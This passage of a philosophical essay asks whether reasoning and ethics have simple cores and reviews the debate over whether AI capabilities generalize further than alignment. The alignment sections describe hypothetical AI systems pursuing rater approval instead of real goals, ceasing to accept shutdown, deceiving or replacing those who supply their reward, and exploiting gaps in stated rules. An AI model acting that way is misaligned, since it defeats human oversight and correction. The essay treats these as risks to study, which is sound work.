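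The choice of reference machine matters here too, and the simple standard gives learners that people can build less protection against a bad choice than it gives the ideal learner, the exact mixture. If program lengths on two machines differ by at most c bits, a network trained under one machine keeps its average guarantee under the other, but η is multiplied by a factor on the order of 4^c, or about a trillion for a difference of 20 bits. The exact mixture's guarantee weakens only in proportion to c.

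### Whether different networks form the same picture of the world

Two models may do the same thing in different ways, so some researchers compare what goes on inside them. For each input, every layer of a network produces a long list of numbers, called the layer's *representation* of that input. Inputs that the network treats as similar have similar lists.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on the same statistical model of reality, whether the networks learn from pictures or text. They suggested that this shared representation might be fairly simple, if scientists are right that the fundamental laws of nature are simple.

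Their main test used 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, they found its ten nearest neighbours in a vision model's representations, and the ten nearest neighbours of its caption in a language model's. The score is the average share of neighbours that appear on both lists. Unrelated models would score about 1%. Better language models scored higher, although they had not been trained on pictures.

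Three papers from 2026 have since narrowed the claim. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that large networks can look alike by chance. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Networks with 24 and 32 layers have 768 pairs to compare, and the best of 768 scores tends to be higher than the best of 100 even if the networks have nothing in common. Some measures also rise automatically when representations contain more numbers. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, then measuring how high the scores still went. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. The networks still placed the same items near each other, but the exact distances no longer matched.

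Even that agreement may be easy to reach with only 1,024 pictures, since any sensible model will group the cars together if there are just a few. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million, and the agreement score for ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With so many cars, a vision model tends to pick ones photographed from the same angle, while a language model picks captions about the same make. Pairs of models trained on the same medium did not lose agreement like this. When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, agreement between pictures and text was stable whatever the collection's size. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

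Koepke and colleagues also found that the scores stop rising with newer language models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, trace this partly to poor captions. They tested 21 language models with careful human-written descriptions. A language model's agreement with a vision model then correlated at 0.66 with its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and at 0.73 with its score on ARC, a set of school science questions. It did not correlate significantly with scores on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Agreement between image and text models reached just over 0.3, compared with about 0.5 between two models of the same medium.

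The models' similarities look much more like shared knowledge than a shared way of reasoning. Cats resemble dogs more than they resemble trucks, and anyone who sorts enough pictures or sentences will find that out. Two encyclopedias can agree on this without containing any method of inference. The convergence therefore gives little support to the idea of a simple mechanism. It fits the idea of a simple learner better, since networks with different data and training objectives ended up with some of the same categories.

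### One factor behind many test scores

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, which suggests a single general ability. The British psychologist Charles Spearman drew the same conclusion about people in 1904, after noticing that children who were good at one school subject tended to be good at others.

One common way to extract such a factor starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test. The researcher rescales every column to have the same average and the same spread. She then looks for the set of weights, with squares that add up to 1, that makes the weighted total of the columns vary as much as possible from model to model. This total is the *first principal component*, and the share of all the variation in the table that it captures measures how nearly one number could replace the whole table. If there are k tests and every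 pair has the same positive correlation r, the share is

(1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k

For ten tests with correlations of 0.6, this comes to 64%. Ten unrelated tests would give 10%.

A large share does not show that a general ability exists. In 1916 another psychologist, Godfrey Thomson, pointed out that many small, independent abilities would produce the same pattern if each test drew on a lot of them. If ten tests each depend on a random half of a thousand unrelated skills, any two tests share about 250 of the 500 skills each one uses, so their correlation is about 0.5. The first component then captures 55% of the variation, although there is no general ability.

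For AI models, a still simpler explanation is the developer's budget. A developer with more money can usually afford more data about law, chemistry and programming. Even if a model's skill in each subject depended only on the data for that subject, all its scores would rise with the budget, and the first component would mostly measure money. Developers also train on much of the same text and adopt each other's methods, so the rows of the table are hardly independent. A dominant factor is consistent with a simple learner whose skills all improve as developers give it more resources, but it is also consistent with many separate mechanisms that improve together for the same reason.

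To test whether skill transfers, researchers have to change one thing and measure the effect on the rest. If more training in one domain improves performance in an unrelated one, the two must share something. Self-play did this kind of experiment, and its learners improved on photographs and speech without any data about either. That makes it much better evidence of transfer than any table of scores. The correlations that Herbst and colleagues report are weak evidence against transfer. If one ability explained everything, including the agreement with vision models, mathematics should have followed the same pattern as general knowledge, and it didn't.

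High scores within a single domain can mislead too. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues described a transformer that predicts the orbits of planets accurately without having learned Newton's law of gravitation. When they trained it further to output the forces on the planets, its answers did not follow the law. The model could predict orbits without the law because a planet's recent positions are usually enough to predict its next one. This is direct evidence against a simple mechanism, at least for that model, because Newton's law is unusually compact and the model predicted well without learning it.

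### General learners and specialists

Sutton's "bitter lesson" remains the best-known case for a simple learner. Sutton argued that researchers who build their own understanding of a subject into an AI system gain an early advantage, then lose it to general methods that make better use of growing computing power. Cowsik and colleagues want to extend the lesson from network design to training data, which people still largely select and prepare by hand.

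Their own results also show the early advantage. They compared self-play with training on sentences from artificial grammars, which people had designed to have the nested structure of language. The grammars gave better results on text and code, but self-play was substantially better on photographs, music and speech. A supporter of specialization can reasonably say that anyone who cares mainly about text should use the grammars. Sutton would presumably say to wait, since his claim is about the long run and these were tiny models.

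Li and Teng's theorem shows the tradeoff in specializing a model. Suppose a developer continues training a general model on a mixture of old and new tasks, with η again at 0.01. If nine tenths of the data come from the new tasks, the limit on the extra error is about 0.2 for the new tasks and about 3 for the old ones. If nine tenths come from the old tasks instead, the limits swap. These limits assume that the network approximates every mixture equally well, but a small network may do better with a narrow range of tasks, which would strengthen the case for specializing. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, small transformers trained on several media did slightly worse on each medium than those trained on it alone, but they did much better on files that mixed the media, and this gain was far larger than the loss.

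The two positions are compatible, because a simple learner can produce specialists. The same training procedure gives a text model or an image model, depending on the data. How much a specialist gains from a general start is still disputed. To measure this, Cowsik and colleagues took a model that had gone through self-play and trained it further on web text, photographs or environmental sounds. They compared it with an otherwise identical model that started with random weights. With sounds, the model with the general start needed 320 million bytes of data to finish learning, against 496 million for the other. With photographs, it needed 421 million against 588 million. But by the end of training, the difference in loss between the two had narrowed considerably. Cowsik and colleagues left the computing power used for self-play out of the comparison because one general model can serve as the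 start for many specialists. At this scale, the general start mostly saved time, and training on data from the domain itself could provide most of the same benefit.

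## The argument that reasoning has a simple core and values do not

Self-play gave small networks some skill with photographs and speech that they had never trained on. A system that acts in the world needs goals, which a predictor doesn't, and those goals may not carry over to new situations as well as its skills do. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster, Yudkowsky argued that "capabilities generalize further than alignment" because reasoning has a simple core and alignment has none. Soares developed the same argument in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system masters fields far from its training and the good behaviour its developers trained into it breaks down.

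### The premises

Neither of them sets the argument out formally, but it needs roughly these premises:

1. Very different tasks teach a learner the same lessons about forming accurate beliefs and making plans that work.
2. False beliefs lead to failed predictions, and training then corrects whatever produced them.
3. The lessons fit together because a short structure explains why they work.
4. That structure leaves open what the system aims at, and a great many aims are stable.
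5. Nothing pushes the system towards the particular aim its developers had in mind.

Soares compares good reasoning to arithmetic. Totals of apples obey the same laws as totals of coins or votes. A learner that adds wrongly will make mistakes with all three, and correcting any of them brings it closer to those laws. He calls this an "attractor well", because training that starts in many different places tends to end up in the same place. The well doesn't determine what the learner aims for, and he sees no similar well for alignment.

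Soares's argument needs something like a simple standard of reasoning that very different training tasks all push a learner towards. The mechanism that does the reasoning doesn't have to be simple. Soares thinks humans are far from perfectly lawful reasoners and still do impressive things, which fits his prediction that the first artificial minds will be piles of kludges. The self-play results are some evidence that training pushes learners towards such a standard. The transformer that predicted orbits without learning Newton's law is evidence that this push can be weak, since a model's predictions may be good enough that nothing corrects the reasoning behind them.

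The difference between beliefs and goals is easiest to see in an example. Suppose an AI system runs a warehouse and overestimates how much weight the shelves can hold. Shelves collapse, and training corrects the mistake. In Yudkowsky's words, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions". Now suppose its beliefs are accurate, but it aims at the manager's approval instead of at correct deliveries. As long as the manager checks every delivery, both aims lead to the same actions, so there is no error to correct. The system also has no reason of its own to change its aim, because it would judge the change by the aim it already has. (Green and grue agree on all the early data too, so priors have some of this freedom, but an emerald examined after *t* refutes one of them.)

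Soares imagines a company that trains AI systems in games and simulations. The systems follow instructions, let designated characters remove them from a game, and answer moral questions correctly. When their abilities leap ahead, the training that stopped them from wishfully underestimating risks still works, because an accurate view of risk helps with almost any goal. But the training that made them accept shutdown fails, because a system that has been shut down can't achieve much. The example illustrates the argument well, but Soares says he is summarising his position and not defending it in full.

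### Whether feedback can correct goals

One objection is that human feedback corrects bad goals as strongly as evidence corrects false beliefs. Developers try to correct a model's goals. They can penalise it for lying just as they penalise it for a wrong prediction, and gradient descent treats the two penalties alike.

Yudkowsky answers that the people who give the feedback make regular, predictable errors, and a learner that fits their answers well will learn the errors too. Suppose raters approve of a bad answer, or reject a good one, in 1% of cases. A goal of "what the raters approve of" predicts every label, while "what is actually good" leaves exceptions that take about 0.08 bits per label to encode, or about 8,000 bits over 100,000 labels. A learner that selects the shortest total description would then choose approval, even if actual goodness were 1,000 bits shorter to specify. Adding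 labels would increase approval's advantage, whereas in the earlier example of water birds, more photographs eventually favoured the right rule.

Skills also support each other in a way that values may not. A flaw in someone's reasoning about chemistry will probably hurt her economics as well, so learning to reason well in one field should help somewhat in the other. Learning to value honesty does not push a system to value kindness in the same way. A critic can reply that feedback becomes more detailed as a system improves. If it has learned never to lie, for example, its trainers can correct it when it tells a murderer where his victim is hiding. This reply seems right, but only for mistakes that the trainers notice.

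Some supporters put the asymmetry in terms of description length. If the laws of intelligence are short and any specification of "do what these people mean" is long, a search that favours short descriptions will find competence before alignment. Suppose the intended goal takes 5,000 bits, and a rival goal that leads to the same actions throughout training takes 500. Under the universal prior, the rival starts with 2^4500 times the weight, and training data that fits both goals equally well will not change that ratio, however much of it there is.

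But these lengths depend on what the system already knows, as they did for Ebtekar and colleagues' predictor. A model that has learned a lot about people may need only a short pointer to that knowledge, perhaps 50 bits, to specify what they value. This weakens the argument from the complexity of values, but it leaves open which pointer training will select, because a pointer to what these people would approve of may be just as short.

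### AIXI and the reward from outside

Hutter's ideal agent gives the free parameter a precise form. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes an agent that acts in cycles. In each cycle it chooses an action and receives an observation together with a number, its reward. A simplified version of his rule scores every possible policy p by

value of p = Σ 2^(−length of q) × (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_m)

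The sum is over programs q, each describing one way the environment might respond. The terms r_1 to r_m are the rewards that policy p would receive from q over the agent's lifetime of m cycles. AIXI follows the policy with the highest value. The weights are again the universal prior, so the formula adds only a total of rewards and a choice of the best policy.

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, calls the AIXI model "completely and essentially uniquely defined", but this description leaves out the reference machine, the lifetime and, above all, the rewards. In 2003 he explained that the rewards come from outside the agent because people will be part of its environment and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". AIXI will learn to win at chess if people give it a reward of 1 for every game it wins, but the same agent, with the same prior and the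 same rule, will learn to lose if they give it that reward for every loss instead.

The usual measure of success for such agents has the same feature. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the Legg–Hutter score, which defines an agent's intelligence as its expected reward over all computable environments and tasks, with more weight on simple ones. No agent scores higher than AIXI by that definition, and an agent counts as intelligent if it is good at obtaining reward, regardless of what the reward is for.

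An ideal reasoner without any particular values is therefore a coherent idea, and its definition is short. But Hutter separated beliefs from rewards when he wrote the definition. Gradient descent might produce systems in which the two aren't separate, and AIXI is not evidence either way.

Supplying a reward doesn't guarantee that an agent will pursue the intended goal either. AIXI maximizes the numbers it receives, not what they stand for. Yudkowsky points out that an agent can also get a high reward by deceiving or replacing the people who provide it.

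### A rational agent and its mirror image

In inverse reinforcement learning, an AI system infers a goal by watching people, so a developer doesn't have to write it down. Because people make mistakes, the system has to work out which actions reflect what they want and which are errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to do this.

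They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those scores into behaviour. The planner includes all her skill and all her biases. If π is her behaviour, then

p(R) = π

The observer has to infer p and R from π. To make this as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows π perfectly and so can predict everything she will ever do.

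Suppose Maria can have soup, cake or a bar of soap for lunch, and always takes the soup.

| Lunch | Scores if she is rational | Scores if she is perfectly anti-rational |
|---|---|---|
| Soup | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Cake | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Soap | −1 | 1 |

On one account, she picks the lunch with the highest score in the middle column, which is soup. On the other, she has the opposite tastes and always does the worst thing for herself, so she picks the lunch with the lowest score in the right-hand column, which is also soup. In general, if −p is the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, then −p applied to −R gives the same behaviour as p applied to R, because the two minus signs cancel.

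Adding two minus signs to a program for one account produces the other, so the two programs differ in length by only a few bits. If the difference is 5 bits, the universal prior favours the shorter one by 32 to 1, and observing more of Maria's lunches won't change those odds, because both accounts predict the same behaviour. Asking her doesn't help, because what she says is also behaviour. If she liked soap but her planner always defeated her aims, she would still insist that she hates it.

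Other absurd accounts are about as short as any account can be. In one, Maria wants nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour whatever the reward. In another, she wants exactly what she does, with a reward of 1 for each action she takes and 0 for every other. Each is a description of her behaviour plus a few lines of code. No correct account can be much shorter, since it must be enough to reproduce her behaviour.

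The proof assumes a programming language in which such conversions are short. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that somebody could design a language in which the sensible account is the single symbol 0 and all its rivals are very long. They also conjecture that the sensible account is longer than the absurd ones, mainly because of how much detail it would need. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's errors would have to specify the size of every such effect.

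*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares the ambiguity with one in physics. If two theories of gravity will always make the same predictions, an engineer can use either one. Two accounts of Maria's preferences can also make the same predictions, but the choice between them matters, because a helper who accepts the anti-rational account will serve her soap.

Armstrong and Mindermann connect their result to Hume's claim that statements about what is never imply what ought to be without a further assumption. People routinely work out what others want, and often agree about it, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and say that people don't learn them from observation.

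The result strongly supports the premise that nothing pushes a system towards the intended goal, at least when behaviour is the only evidence and simplicity is the only bias. It doesn't show that the missing assumptions are long or hard to supply. For example, the short assumption that "people usually do better than chance at getting what they want" rules out the account on which Maria wants soap. It doesn't rule out the account on which she wants to do exactly what she does, so more would be needed, but nobody has shown how much.

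### Evolution as a precedent

Yudkowsky and Soares's main evidence that goals fail to carry over in practice is human evolution. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes, including through relatives. It gave our ancestors hunger and sexual desire, which promoted fitness well enough on the savannah. Their descendants went to the Moon, so their abilities carried over to conditions very unlike the savannah. But when people became able to understand genetic fitness, they didn't adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms, which let them satisfy sexual desire without reproducing.

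Quintin Pope (2023), in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, answers that this happened for reasons specific to evolution. Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only small genetic changes pass to the next generation. Human culture removed this bottleneck. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. He estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives them, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

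On this account, human ability rose suddenly because humans began to use a huge amount of learning that had previously gone to waste, so the rise doesn't require a simple core. AI developers don't waste learning like this, because they put most of their computing power into a single large training run instead of millions of short-lived ones. So Pope sees no reason to expect a similar jump from AI.

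He also denies that people's indifference to genetic fitness is a case of goals failing to carry over. That would require the same trained system to behave differently in a new environment. But people today grew up in the modern world, and their brains learned from its rewards throughout their lives. In machine learning terms, people today and their ancestors are separate training runs on different data.

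Pope's objections greatly weaken the analogy, especially as evidence about current training methods. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training. But he thinks Pope's explanation of human progress leaves out that people, besides passing ideas on, have to select the ones that make sense and build on them. For example, mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, even though nobody had given them any new data.

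Byrnes replaces evolution with an imaginary designer called Ev. She designs human brains 100,000 years ago, making them able to learn and giving them drives such as a taste for sugar and an aversion to pain. She tests her design in Africa, where it leads to sensible behaviour, and then leaves it alone. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control. The drives still work, but people have created options that she never considered when she chose those drives. This comparison avoids Pope's objection about separate training runs, because Ev is like a programmer who chooses what a system will find rewarding and then lets it keep learning.

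Others, including Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, think such a designer should be fairly pleased, since humans are numerous and most still want children. Byrnes replies that the storyteller decides her exact goal, so there is no fact about whether she would be pleased. He claims only that she would be surprised. A surprise could still be a disaster, but this conclusion is much weaker than Yudkowsky's.

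### Knowing what people value

As Byrnes summarises them, Pope and Beren Millidge, who wrote on the subject in 2024, reach the opposite conclusion. They think alignment could generalize *further* than capabilities, because it is usually easier to tell what people want than to bring it about. Byrnes, for example, does not know how to make a super-plague, but he knows he is against making one. If people can give an AI system their preferences at all, those preferences will already cover many things that nobody yet knows how to do.

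Two facts support this. Checking a solution often takes much less work than finding it, in mathematics and in daily life. People also write about their values constantly, so a language model learns a lot about them from ordinary text before its developers try to align it. A system that is unsure whether people would want something can ask them or leave it undone.

If values are this easy to learn, it matters less whether they have a simple core. A model that sees enough text can learn to spell English words even though no short rule generates the spellings, and it may learn human values the same way.

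The usual reply is that knowing what people value is different from being motivated by it. A con artist may understand his victim's hopes better than her friends do, without caring about them. Soares anticipated this exchange in 2022, writing that a language model's success on moral questions is not much evidence either way about how hard alignment is. He compared it to chimpanzees following human cues better than squirrels do. That ability wouldn't make a more intelligent chimpanzee any more likely to give up its hunger and eat purely to maximize its genetic fitness.

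This rejoinder is correct, but if a capable model already contains an accurate description of human values, their complexity is no longer the main obstacle. The remaining claim is that training won't connect the description to what the system does in unfamiliar situations. Experiments on trained models can test that claim better than analogies can.

Soares accepts that his view is awkward to test. He expects AI systems to behave well before the sharp left turn, so seeing them do so doesn't count against his view. He says he might change his mind if he gained a technical understanding of intelligence, or if AI systems passed certain thresholds of ability without such a turn, but he can't specify the thresholds in advance.

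### Supervised or on their own

Byrnes traces much of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much AI systems will do on their own. Optimists tend to picture a person involved at nearly every step, who can say what she thinks of each new discovery, so corrections to the system's goals keep up with its abilities. Pessimists picture a system that generates ideas, selects among them and builds on the results for a long time without supervision. Like the people in the story of Ev, it will create options that nobody considered during its training. It will still be able to use experiments and logical consistency to learn which ideas are true, but it has no comparable test for which outcomes are good.

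This explains how each side can find its own argument obvious. The claim that feedback corrects goals is plausible for the supervised system and much less so for the autonomous one. Byrnes leans towards pessimism because he expects people to build autonomous systems eventually, but he doesn't think good motives are doomed to fail in them, though he doesn't expect them to hold by default either.

In January 2025 he judged that publicly available models could not yet select and accumulate ideas to any significant degree, and noted that AI had not proved any long-standing conjecture by itself. AI systems have since proved several. But mathematics is a special case, because a proof checker can verify results that a human mathematician would otherwise have to judge. Byrnes asks what happens in law, strategy or moral philosophy, which have no such checker.

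Yudkowsky and Soares have not softened their argument. In September 2025 they published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which, according to *IABIED Book Review*, argues that building superintelligent AI in the near future would almost certainly cause human extinction. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), responding to critics of their own work, wrote that the book is the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom.

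Byrnes's latest version of the argument no longer depends on reasoning having a simple core. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) mentions the "true core nature of intelligence" only as an imaginary opponent's topic, which Byrnes declines to discuss. He argues instead that only two ways of getting an AI system to do impressive things work in practice. The system can imitate skilled people, in which case it tends to pick up their decency along with their skill, or it can search for actions that bring about a particular outcome. He thinks the second kind of system will be ruthless unless its designers find a way to prevent it, because the search will exploit any difference between the goal they wrote and the goal they meant. For example, it will treat a rule against lying as a rule against getting caught.

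He believes that today's language models get nearly all their ability from imitation, and that only search can take a system far beyond what people already know. Both claims are open to dispute. A commenter on his essay objected that developers increasingly rely on reinforcement learning, and that a model that starts by imitating people might keep human-like goals as it becomes more capable.

Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years and build a new science there, as humans did. He thinks that, over so long a time, only the consequences of new ideas could have reliably guided which ones the models kept. What the models had learned from human writing would matter less and less as the centuries passed. Nobody outside ever looks in, so the thought experiment gives little guidance about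 a system whose work people inspect every day.

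## The argument that moral and inductive judgment stand or fall together

The 2022 argument about AI relies partly on the fact that a capable reasoner could pursue almost any goal. But a capable learner could also start from almost any prior, and it can't use data to choose that prior. So if the range of possible goals shows that ethics has no core, the range of possible priors seems to show the same about induction.

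Moral and inductive judgments are both *normative judgments*, meaning they concern what people ought to do, value or believe, as opposed to what is the case. A statistician who prefers the simpler of two curves that fit the data equally well is applying a standard of good reasoning, not reporting an observation.

### Simplicity as a value

In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, Putnam (2004) counts coherence and simplicity as values and argues that scientists can't choose between theories without them. Carnap tried for years to replace such judgments with an algorithm for selecting hypotheses, but in Putnam's view he failed.

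Putnam, following the philosopher Roderick Firth, points out that the past success of simple theories can't independently justify preferring simplicity, because people use standards such as simplicity to decide which theories are true and which records of past science to trust. He accepts that the justification may be circular but calls it "still justification enough for most of us". But someone who accepts a circular defence of induction needs a reason to reject a circular defence of ethics.

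In *The Normative Web* (2007), Terence Cuneo turned the comparison into an argument against *moral error theory*, the view that all moral judgments are mistaken because there are no moral facts. He argues that if there are no moral facts, there are no facts about what anyone ought to believe either. But he says there must be facts about what people ought to believe, since otherwise nobody could have a reason to believe error theory. He concludes that there are moral facts.

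He defends the first step by arguing that facts about what we ought to believe share the features that make people suspicious of moral facts. Both are supposed to bind us whatever we want, both fit awkwardly into a scientific picture of the world, and people disagree endlessly about both. For example, a man who wants to think the worst of his neighbour still has good reason to believe she is brave if he sees her rescue children from a fire.

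Cuneo's argument concerns whether normative facts exist, and a fact can exist without any short principle behind it. A parallel argument about cores would go like this:

1. If the general principles of a subject leave open a choice that evidence can't settle, the subject has no core.
2. General principles of ethics leave open whose interests count, and how much.
3. Bayes' rule leaves open the prior, and the universal prior leaves open the reference machine.
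4. So neither ethics nor induction has a core.

Someone who thinks induction has a core will want to reject the first premise. That seems reasonable, because a compact rule can determine many conclusions even if someone has to supply its inputs. But without that premise, the open choice of goals no longer shows that ethics lacks a core. To maintain that induction has a core and ethics doesn't, they need to find some other difference between the two.

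### Whether truth makes the difference

In *Morality and Epistemic Judgment* (2019), Christopher Cowie argues that this kind of parity argument fails. He thinks that reasons for belief are "institutional", like reasons in chess or etiquette, and that the institution's only aims are to believe truths and avoid falsehoods. Moral reasons are supposed to have an authority that no institution gives them. An error theorist can therefore reject moral reasons and keep reasons for belief. Cowie concludes only that the analogy fails to refute error theory, not that error theory is true.

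Part of Cowie's evidence comes from trivial truths. We have excellent evidence that a certain brick weighs more than a certain pea, but nobody fails in any duty by having no opinion about it. Cuneo and Case, in their review *Morality and Epistemic Judgement*, answer that we have reason to believe what contributes to understanding or wisdom, which trivial truths rarely do. They also imagine people whose machines satisfy their every desire, so true beliefs are no longer useful to them, and think these people would still have reason to avoid superstition. Cowie may not share that intuition, and it is hard to see what would settle the disagreement. *No Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* (2025) concludes that objections like theirs will not persuade anyone who already doubts that reasons can apply to people regardless of their aims.

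A reviewer of Cuneo's book made the simpler suggestion that "A is a reason to believe B" may often mean only that A raises the probability of B, as smoke does for fire. The reviewer imagines intelligent cows and intelligent seals finding an accurate manual on catching fish. The cows admire it as research, while the seals treat it as advice. On this view, facts about evidence guide people as the manual guides the seals, because everyone has an interest in getting things right.

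Unchecked predictions are a good test of how much the truth can settle. Before Goodman's date *t*, two gemologists could both want to believe the truth and have seen the same emeralds, yet one could strongly favour "green" and the other "grue". The advice to believe what is true doesn't favour either of them. The reviewer's formula doesn't either, because the emeralds so far support both hypotheses equally.

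If the second gemologist gave "green" a starting weight of one in a thousand and emeralds stay green after *t*, the regret bound limits her total log loss to about 10 bits.

Moral disagreements have no such limit. Two people may disagree about whether to break a promise to a dying friend when a stranger would gain slightly more from breaking it. They can still agree about everything that will happen in either case. No observation is then more probable on one view than on the other, so Bayes' rule leaves their odds unchanged. *Reflective Equilibria and the Hunt for a Formalized Pragmatism* similarly contrasts forecasts, which have outcomes, with normative questions, which have no observable ground truth.

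Cowie is therefore right that truth makes a difference, but it does so only through feedback. Feedback limits how much error a bad prior can cause in the long run, but it doesn't help anyone choose a prior today, and some predictions are never tested. A doctor who gives a patient one drug will never observe what another drug would have done for that patient at that moment. On such questions, her prior works much as a moral premise does.

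### Three short principles

The parity argument leaves open whether ethics has a compact principle at all. The most mathematical candidate comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who proved his *aggregation theorem* in 1955. It has three premises:

- Each person ranks risky prospects by expected utility. That is, some function u gives each outcome a number, and the person prefers the prospect with the higher average.
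- The overall ranking, which represents what is better for the group, works the same way, with its own function U.
- If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, the overall ranking is too. If one prospect is better for someone and worse for nobody, it ranks higher. (Economists call this the *Pareto* condition.)

It follows that, apart from an arbitrary constant, the overall utility of an outcome x is a weighted sum of individual utilities:

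U(x) = w(1)u_1(x) + w(2)u_2(x) + … + w(n)u_n(x)

A case with two people shows why. Ann and Ben each get a utility of 1 from a concert ticket and 0 without one, and neither cares whether the other goes. In the first lottery, a coin toss decides whether both get tickets or neither does. In the second, it decides which of them gets the only ticket. Each person has an expected utility of 1/2 in both lotteries, so both are indifferent, and the overall ranking must be indifferent too. Therefore

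U(both) + U(neither) = U(Ann only) + U(Ben only)

If U(neither) is 0, the value of both tickets is exactly the sum of the values of each ticket alone.

This example also shows why someone might reject the Pareto condition. A person who cares about equality could prefer the first lottery, because it never leaves one of them at home while the other enjoys the concert, but the condition rules this preference out. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that the conclusion still holds approximately when the premises nearly hold.

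A more common objection is that utilities in Harsanyi's sense describe how people rank risks and need not measure how well people's lives go. Suppose everyone is cautious, so that each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Giving one person 100 units of well-being and another none produces a total utility of 10, while giving each 50 produces about 14.1. The weighted sum then favours the equal division, although a utilitarian who adds up well-being is indifferent. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) describe how the economist Amartya Sen dismissed the theorem as hardly relevant to social ethics. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi by denying that "well-being" has a precise quantitative meaning of its own that utility could fail to capture.

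Harsanyi's sum and the mixture of predictors behind the universal prior are both weighted sums, each supported by a short proof that leaves the weights open. Ethics has an advantage in setting them, because a finite number of people can all have equal weight and infinitely many programs can't. *Measure of Morality* (2025) gets equal weights by adding an impartiality condition, under which it makes no difference who occupies which position. But equal weights mean little until someone fixes the units of utility. Ann's utilities describe her preferences just as well if they are all multiplied by ten, yet this has the same effect on the sum as giving her ten times the weight. The choice of units therefore matters in much the same way as the choice of reference machine.

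Immanuel Kant's principle is shorter still: act only on a maxim, or personal policy, that you could will as a universal law. A policy of borrowing money on false promises fails, since nobody would believe such promises if everyone made them. But a policy of making false promises only on the last Tuesday in May, to people with eleven letters in their names, could be a universal law without making people much less willing to believe promises. To exclude this policy, one must already know which features of an action belong in its maxim. Goodman's riddle raises the same problem for induction.

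Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that the best versions of the main moral traditions condemn the same acts: Kantian ethics, consequentialism (based on results) and contractualism (based on principles that nobody could reasonably reject). He compared their defenders to people climbing the same mountain from different sides.

Agreement of this kind can be strong evidence. In the 1930s, several very different definitions of "computable" turned out to pick out exactly the same functions, which convinced most mathematicians that they had found something real. But those definitions agreed without revision, whereas Parfit revised each moral theory before they agreed. A person also has to judge what is best and what is reasonable before applying his combined principle.

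### The complexity of value

In essays from 2007 to 2009, Yudkowsky argued that no short formula captures what people value. He imagined a machine that grants wishes literally. A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks it to move her far from the building's centre, and the machine blows up the building, throwing her body clear. Any repair to the wish leaves out something else the man cares about. Yudkowsky also thought that a future containing nearly everything people value could still be worthless if one thing were missing. For example, a future without the human dislike of boredom might consist of one excellent experience repeated forever. He traced this complexity to the many separate drives that evolution gave people.

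This seems right about the content of human values, but it doesn't conflict with Harsanyi's theorem. The rule for adding up utilities takes one line, while the utility functions contain everything people care about and may take an enormous number of bits to write down. Induction has a similar division, since Ebtekar and colleagues' predictor has a short definition but gets most of its early success from the knowledge in its store. Complexity of value is a strong objection to defining the good in a sentence, but a weaker one to a short rule that takes people's preferences as input. That rule still needs decisions about animals, future people and preferences for cruelty, and those might not be short.

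### Reasons that change direction

Other philosophers doubt that even the rule for combining considerations is compact. In 1930 W. D. Ross proposed a list of basic duties, including duties to keep promises, show gratitude and help others. Each always counts for something, but they can conflict. Someone who sees a car accident on the way to a promised lunch should stop to help, but shouldn't miss the lunch to give a stranger some trivial benefit. Ross gave no formula for weighing the duties against each other.

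Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that considerations like these always count in the same direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* illustrates his view with illegality. The fact that an action is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but if the law interferes in private matters it shouldn't regulate, the illegality can be a reason to do it as a protest. Dancy thinks good moral judgment doesn't depend on principles, a position called *moral particularism*. In his view, a morally wise person knows many ways in which cruelty, for example, can matter to a decision, and these ways need not have a common element.

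Particularists hold the same view about reasons for belief. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to think it is red. But for someone who has taken a drug that makes red things look blue and blue things look red, its looking red is a reason to think it is blue. Particularists use this case to argue that reasons in general depend on context, not just moral ones.

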